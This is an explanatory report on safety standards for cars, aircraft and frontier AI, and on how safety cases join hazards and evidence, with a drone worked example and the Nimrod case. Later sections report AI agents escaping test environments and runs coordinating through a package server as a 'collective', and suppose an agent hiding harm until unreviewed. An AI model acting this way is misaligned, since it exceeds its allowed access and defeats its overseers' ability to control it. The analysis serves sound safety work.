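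Carmakers use separate standards for harm caused by faults and harm that occurs without them. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Each hazardous event gets a risk class, and classes A to D require increasingly rigorous development. Language models assigned these risk classes poorly in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though everything works as designed, for example when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Developers change the design to deal with the hazardous situations they already know about, and use simulation and road tests to search for ones they have not thought of. They cannot count the unknown situations directly, but ten surprises in the last 100,000 miles of testing would be good reason to expect more. An annex presents STPA as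 one way to do the analysis. A separate cybersecurity standard covers deliberate attacks, so a team that followed each document in isolation would lose the advantage of analysing accidents and attacks together.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to AI components and includes requirements for datasets. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is an interim document that ISO must review within three years. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and provides long lists of topics to consider, but sets no minimum performance on the road.

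### Military systems

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, bases the safety work a program needs on how much control it has and how much harm it could do. A program that acts by itself and could cause a catastrophe needs the most work: analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. A program that only advises an operator needs less. This treats autonomy sensibly, but analysing a neural network's code is no more informative than measuring its coverage. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

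In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) recommends surrounding the AI with ordinary software that rejects bad sensor data and blocks commands outside set limits. Engineers would monitor the system in use and test every update before installing it. The advice is sound for limits that a program can check, such as a maximum speed. It is less helpful for deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance, because the checking program would need to recognise the vehicle too. Camacho works for Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools.

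### Compulsory safety cases for self-driving cars

Regulators have moved furthest on self-driving cars. By 2022, the European Union had rules under which authorities check whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic situations, hazards and risks. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation of its kind. The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case and show that they manage safety throughout the vehicle's life.

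The UN rules come in two forms because countries approve cars differently. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It will count as adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to the notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model for national rules and also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

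Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules took about ten years to finalise and do not set a single performance figure that every car must meet. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring cars after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could train a car to pass it.

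Regulation 185 also uses coverage, in this case of the operational design domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its main provisions, which require manufacturers to explain how they choose scenarios for normal driving, emergencies and system failures, and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge coverage. Assessors then consider results from simulation, test tracks and public roads together. Since road testing is one of these three sources, Foretellix, which sells tools for this work, goes too far when it adds that miles driven are not evidence. But a million miles on an empty motorway would clearly be little evidence of how a vehicle would perform on city streets.

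The manufacturer chooses the measure and the target, and the authority decides whether the coverage is "reasonable". Two authorities could reach different decisions on the same car, even though countries using Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals. In November 2026, the forum received a non-binding guidance document meant to make such decisions more consistent.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, appeared on the same day as the UN notice. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within their domain. Xiao and Ge (2026) point out in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the 2024 standard it replaces was voluntary.

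In March, IGARR's *China* (2026) listed assessment of the safety case among the methods in China's standard for autonomous driving systems. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the final version also requires simulation, field and road tests. China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules were based on the UN draft but more detailed. For example, if the person in a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and stop at the roadside, or stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. Li Jun, an engineering professor at Tsinghua University, told Sina Auto in *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026) that companies must now explain why a car is safe within its operating domain, what their argument assumes and what risk remains.

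The United States has not gone as far. Its road safety agency is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

Neither the UN rules nor China's settle how to assess a car that uses a single learned model for everything from detecting the road to choosing a manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Japan warned the UN working group in October 2026 that such models make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its root cause after an accident. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list compiled with the help of language models, records that in November China began consulting on six guidance documents about AI in vehicles, two of them on these single-model systems. It also reports a proposed deadline of January 2029 for the final drafts of the next UN amendments.

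### What frontier AI laws require

Developers of the most capable AI models face lighter duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models, protects them from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

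In the EU, providers of AI models with systemic risk must address dangers such as cyber attacks and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to identify risks through a structured process, write risk scenarios, and use "state-of-the-art" methods to model how each risk could lead to harm.

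Neither SB 53 nor the code names STPA, fault trees or any other hazard-analysis method. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping lists FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA as possible bases for a manufacturer's analysis, and accepts similar methods. Leaving the choice open is reasonable in a young field, especially since the experiments do not clearly favour one method. But an AI company could comply by holding a workshop and writing down whatever the participants thought of. A law could prevent this without prescribing a method by requiring the company to publish how it searched for hazards and which parts of its organisation it left out.

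The bigger difference from aviation is in who sets the target and who checks the evidence before use.

| Product | Who sets the safety target | Check from outside before use |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | The regulator, with a limit for each severity | The regulator must certify the design |
| Self-driving car under Regulation 185 | The UN rules in general terms, and the manufacturer for test coverage | An authority must accept the safety case |
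| Frontier model in California | The developer, in its published framework | None required |
| Frontier model in the EU | The developer, in a framework that signatories of the code send to regulators | No approval needed, though the code generally calls for outside evaluators |

An annual audit would strengthen the last two arrangements, but its value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework could approve a company whose framework is poor.

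### Escapes from test environments

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models test how far these laws reach. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

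Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to rely on the AI Act's research exemption. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree and think the Act covers only models already on sale.

Under the official's reading, a company could run a test with an open internet connection without breaking any rule until the model used the connection. The law would apply only to the loss, although the hazard is what the company can control. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would give companies a stronger reason to check the connection before a test.

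California's law covers internal use, but the incidents that Anthropic disclosed probably fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly involves death, injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt in these incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

### Approval and accident rates

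A regulator's approval shows that a company produced the required evidence, but it does not show that fewer people will die. After the UN vote, the motoring federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* described the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

Accident rates are hard to measure before approval. Road accidents in America kill roughly 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were safer. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need about 34 years to drive that far. A large commercial fleet could do it much sooner, but only after regulators had allowed it on the road.

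Regulators could use near misses as an earlier signal. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN group used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the records came from human drivers, who crash partly because they are tired or distracted. A self-driving car might keep a safe distance and still fail to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, so the measure needs testing on automated fleets.

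The fall in airline accident rates is the best argument that strict approval works, although engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades. China's timetable could provide a more direct test for cars, because between July 2027 and July 2028 new types will have to meet the standard and existing types will not. Researchers could compare the two groups' crash rates per mile on the same roads, adjusting for weather and time of day. They would still have to separate the effect of the standard from that of newer sensors and software, for instance by measuring how much existing models improve when manufacturers change them to comply by 2028.

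## Safety cases: joining hazards and evidence in one argument

A manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless car under the new UN rules will have a hazard analysis, simulation results, road-test records and a description of the conditions the car can handle. No single one of these shows why the car is safe enough. The safety case is the argument that connects them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear engineers formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

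### A safety case for one constraint

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of flow chart in which each shape has a fixed meaning. Rectangles are goals, the claims to be supported. Parallelograms are strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Circles are solutions, which point to evidence. Other shapes record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. In 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

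STPA gave the delivery drone the constraint that its flight software must not give "descend" when a person, animal or obstacle is in the landing spot. The part of the safety case that deals with people might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The drone descends onto a person less than once in a million deliveries |
| Context C1 | Daylight, light wind and no snow, with a heat camera and version 3 of the detector |
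| Strategy S1 | Consider each way, found with STPA, in which the software could give "descend" with a person in the spot |
| Goal G2 | The detector and the heat camera almost never miss the same person |
| Assumption A1 | The two devices miss people independently |
| Solution for G2 | Tests with no misses in 3,000 photographs or in 300 heat images |
| Goal G3 | The software gives "descend" only while both devices report a clear spot |
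| Solution for G3 | Code review and tests of every combination of reports |
| Goal G4 | Nobody can alter a report on its way to the software |
| Solution for G4 | The results of a red-team attack |
| Goal G5 | The STPA found every scenario that matters |
| Solution for G5 | The STPA records and a second analysis by another team |

The test results support G2 only through some arithmetic. With 95 per cent confidence, the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 and the heat camera fewer than one in 100. If A1 is true, both miss the same person less than once in 100,000 times. Suppose that somebody is in the landing spot on one delivery in 100. The drone would then descend onto a person at most about once in ten million deliveries:

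0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

This is ten times better than G1 requires. Writing out the step also lets a reviewer question it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader of such a case can check that the tests took place but can't see why they were enough to support the claim.

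### How a counter-argument defeats a claim

The weakest element here is A1. On a very hot afternoon, shaded ground can be about as warm as skin, so a person lying on it hardly stands out on a heat camera. Shade is also where the detector does worst, and where a child is likely to lie down on a hot day. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people in landing spots is a child in dark clothes lying in the shade on such a day, and that both devices miss a quarter of these children. This group alone would produce the following rate:

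0.001 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0000025

That is one descent onto a child in 400,000 deliveries, so G1 is false. Both sets of test results could still be accurate, because children like this would rarely appear in the tests.

Safety engineers call this kind of counter-argument a defeater. This one breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. A defeater can also discredit the evidence, for instance by showing that most of the photographs came from the same few gardens. Or it can contradict the claim, as a video of the drone landing on a dummy would.

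The team could respond by lowering parcels on a line instead of landing. It could also narrow the context by banning deliveries above 30°C, which would be cheaper. But the ban would need a control to keep the drone on the ground on hot days, and that control would need its own goal and evidence. The team should leave the defeater in the safety case beside its answer, so that a manager who later wants to offer summer deliveries can see what the ban was for.

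Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the goals G2 to G5, and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer can be only about 81 per cent confident that all four are true:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

More testing could raise confidence in G2 or G3. G5 is harder to improve, because nobody can prove that an STPA is complete.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written with a Ministry of Defence team. QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation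 of Deviance*.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that it left 40 per cent of the risks open or improperly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could meet hot pipes. Nimrod crews and engineers had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

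The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it appeared. Much of it came from when the aircraft were younger, and the fleet had been flying more intensively since the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see the leaks as normal.

The review concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). This is plausible, but it is a hindsight judgement about one accident. A maintenance engineer might have noticed the same fuel couplings and pipes without a safety case. The Nimrod is better evidence that a poor safety case can do harm, because people stop looking for risks they believe somebody has already dealt with.

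Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Reviewers who expect the answer to be yes

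Safety cases may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the top box of the diagram states the desired conclusion and every box below is there to support it. Haddon-Cave warns that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who found that colourful diagrams make authors and readers overconfident, and that people with the skill to challenge a case are often missing. The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

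These are experienced people's observations, not measurements. The laboratory evidence for confirmation bias comes mostly from other tasks. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, students had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most tested sequences that fitted their first guess and announced a wrong rule before they found the right one, which was that the numbers increase. A professional reviewer has more reason to be sceptical than those students did, but may also be under pressure from an employer to meet a launch date.

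Researchers could measure the effect in reviewers by planting ten flaws in a safety case, then asking half the reviewers whether the evidence supports the top claim and the other half how the system is most likely to kill someone. If the second group found many more of the flaws without raising many more false alarms, regulators could improve their reviews just by changing the question.

### A template for AI

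The drone's safety case depends on a learned detector, but the drone has only one job. Developers of general-purpose AI may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and companies that build products on someone else's model may find that its owner has changed it without notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and produced a template for such systems. It uses claims, arguments and evidence, a close relative of GSN. Their types of claim differ mainly in what would defeat them:

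| Type of claim | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The assistant is acceptably safe for summarising a company's documents | A serious harm that nobody considered |
| Marginal | The new version is at least as safe as the old one | The old version was never shown to be safe |
| Constrained | The assistant is safe with text from internal sources | Staff paste in text from the web |
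| Limited by outside controls | The assistant cannot reach the internet | Another program on the same machine can |
| Limited by the model itself | The model cannot do serious harm, however people use it | A new way of prompting it reveals an ability that tests missed |

The evidence can come from tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records of real use, or study of the model's inner workings. The template also sorts the arguments that link evidence to claims, some of which are much weaker than others. One accepted argument is that a system follows the developer's safety framework, and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The developer can easily document that the system follows the framework, but the argument also depends on the framework ruling out unacceptable risk, which is no easier to establish than the original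 claim.

Marginal claims have a different weakness, which grows over time. Suppose that a developer tolerates up to 5 per cent more harmful answers in each new version than in the one before, to allow for noise in the tests. After ten updates, each just inside the limit, the model could give 63 per cent more harmful answers than the original:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

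Lee and colleagues applied the template to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. There are no correct scores to compare with, so they claimed the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two humans.

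If those percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid. Agreement is also a poor measure of fairness, because an AI that shared its human colleague's prejudice against small firms would agree with them more often and so improve the score. The pilot's 5 per cent limit is confusing too, because the researchers define it as the maximum difference between the two processes but compare it with the AI process's own rate of 2.8 per cent. Under their definition, the AI process could be inconsistent 7.9 per cent of the time and still count as no worse than the humans.

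The literature review is more useful than the pilot. Many safety cases in it compared a system with a baseline without showing that the baseline was safe, and many did not state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. The drone's safety case would share this last fault if nobody had to reopen it after a near miss.

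### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Two papers shaped most later work on safety cases for the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that both companies and regulators use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which developers first assess how each part of a system could cause a catastrophe alone, and then how the parts could do so together.

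Both papers recommend safety cases partly because other industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues, who work in the safety-engineering tradition at York, reply that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it, which they think developers mostly haven't done. Aviation engineers start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the aircraft is scrapped. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. But an airliner is not safe merely because it did not crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as removing information about weapons from the training data.

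Feakins and colleagues also object to how the AI papers choose their hazards. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes hazardous only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide. Bow doors left open at sea are a hazard whether a ferry carries five people or five hundred, and an analyst who recognizes the hazard only at five hundred will ignore useful warnings.

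The criticism is mostly fair, but AI developers have a reason to rely on late testing. An aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker spar will affect a wing, so the design is evidence of the wing's strength. Nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour, so the change is weak evidence of safety until somebody tests the result. A record of early decisions would still show which dangers the developers considered and when.

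Feakins and colleagues' own example, offered as a basic illustration, also has a gap. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it covers only two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Even a perfect argument about both would not support the top goal if the model could also shut down a power grid.

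### System cards and risk reports

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card, or model card, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic released one with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194*. Some developers also publish risk reports focusing on how a model could cause severe harm and why the developer considers the risk acceptable.

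A system card contains much of the evidence that a safety case needs, but its chapters tend to be organised by test rather than by claim. A reader can learn that a model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests without learning why 99 per cent is enough, or which result would have stopped the release. A risk report is closer to a safety case because it argues for a conclusion. To be as easy to check as the drone's safety case, it would also have to list its assumptions, the strongest counter-arguments and the changes that would make it out of date.

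The documents also differ in who takes responsibility. In established practice, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues say that AI developers make this decision implicitly when they publish a system card and release the model. Outsiders often cannot tell who made it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) notes that even the risk assessment California requires for internal use has no publicly named owner.

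Anthropic wrote in 2024 that some of its commitments took the form of safety cases. The cleanest argument at the time was that its models could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic added that for models with sophisticated strategic abilities, it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case that ruled out certain threats.

### Long's objection: what is the system?

Austin Long, a doctoral student among York's safety engineers, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than poor practice. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (November 2026), Long argues that engineers cannot simply apply their methods to advanced AI, because the first steps raise unsolved scientific questions about what an agent is, where it ends and what it means for it to have goals. The field that studies these questions is called agent foundations.

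An engineer must first draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer is responsible for things no designer can control. The engineer must then specify the operating conditions and intended use, and decide what counts as harm.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to define the system a safety case covers, which is the first step in writing one. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how models in supposedly separate test runs used an internal package server as a message board to pool what they had learned. Some of the agents called themselves a "collective", according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, a single run, or the whole group with its message board. A safety case for a single run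 would have left out the cooperation between runs.

A general-purpose model's uses and harms are also hard to define. A drone's makers can list the gardens it may land in, but a general-purpose model's users can ask it for anything, and some of them are attackers. Safety engineers usually exclude adversarial use, but doing so in AI security would leave out much of the problem. Most people would count a stolen password as a harm, but they would disagree about whether a chatbot harms someone by talking them out of a religion.

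### Narrow claims, one stage at a time

Engineers can avoid some of these questions by claiming less. For example, they can claim that no program on a company's test network can open a connection to the outside world. The boundary here is a set of machines and cables, so the claim means the same thing whether the agent is one run or a thousand cooperating runs, and a network engineer can test it without a theory of agency. If the claim had been true, the models could not have reached Hugging Face. Autio makes the compatible point that the useful boundary is the one that matters for evaluating the system and intervening in it.

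*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also supports applying established principles to general-purpose models, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. A company could follow them by widening a coding agent's use in stages, with a new claim for each stage:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Nothing on the test network can reach other systems | Attempts by a red team to get out | Any unexplained outside connection |
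| Use by staff, with every change held for review | Harmful changes do not reach the company's products | Deliberately flawed changes that reviewers must catch | A missed flaw, or more code than reviewers can read |
| Use by customers | Harmful changes are rare enough, and customers can undo them | Records from the second stage and drills in restoring old versions | A new model, new tools or a serious incident |

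The first claim hardly depends on the model's goals, but the third depends on them much more, and the evidence may not be enough to support it. Suppose that reviewers check 10,000 of the agent's changes in the second stage and find none harmful. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about three in 10,000 are harmful. If customers then accept a million changes a month, almost 300 of them could still be harmful. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody reviews its work, but reviewers would also find no harmful changes in the second stage if the agent were waiting until the third to do harm.

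Long's objection is therefore strongest against claims about a model's character. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such a claim requires. Developers would train a model through debate and then have to show that it had become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that it would stay honest after release, and that its users could tolerate some errors. Separating these claims lets researchers work on each one, but the sketch also lists open problems that they would have to solve before the argument became compelling.

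Narrow claims also do not necessarily establish a broad one. A company might show that its test network is sealed, that its reviewers catch planted flaws and that its customers can restore old code, and still have no argument about an agent that persuades a reviewer to change the rules. A hazard analysis is needed to find dangers that none of the claims address. The company also has to keep the model within the uses its safety argument covers, which is hard when the product's main attraction is that people can use it for almost anything.
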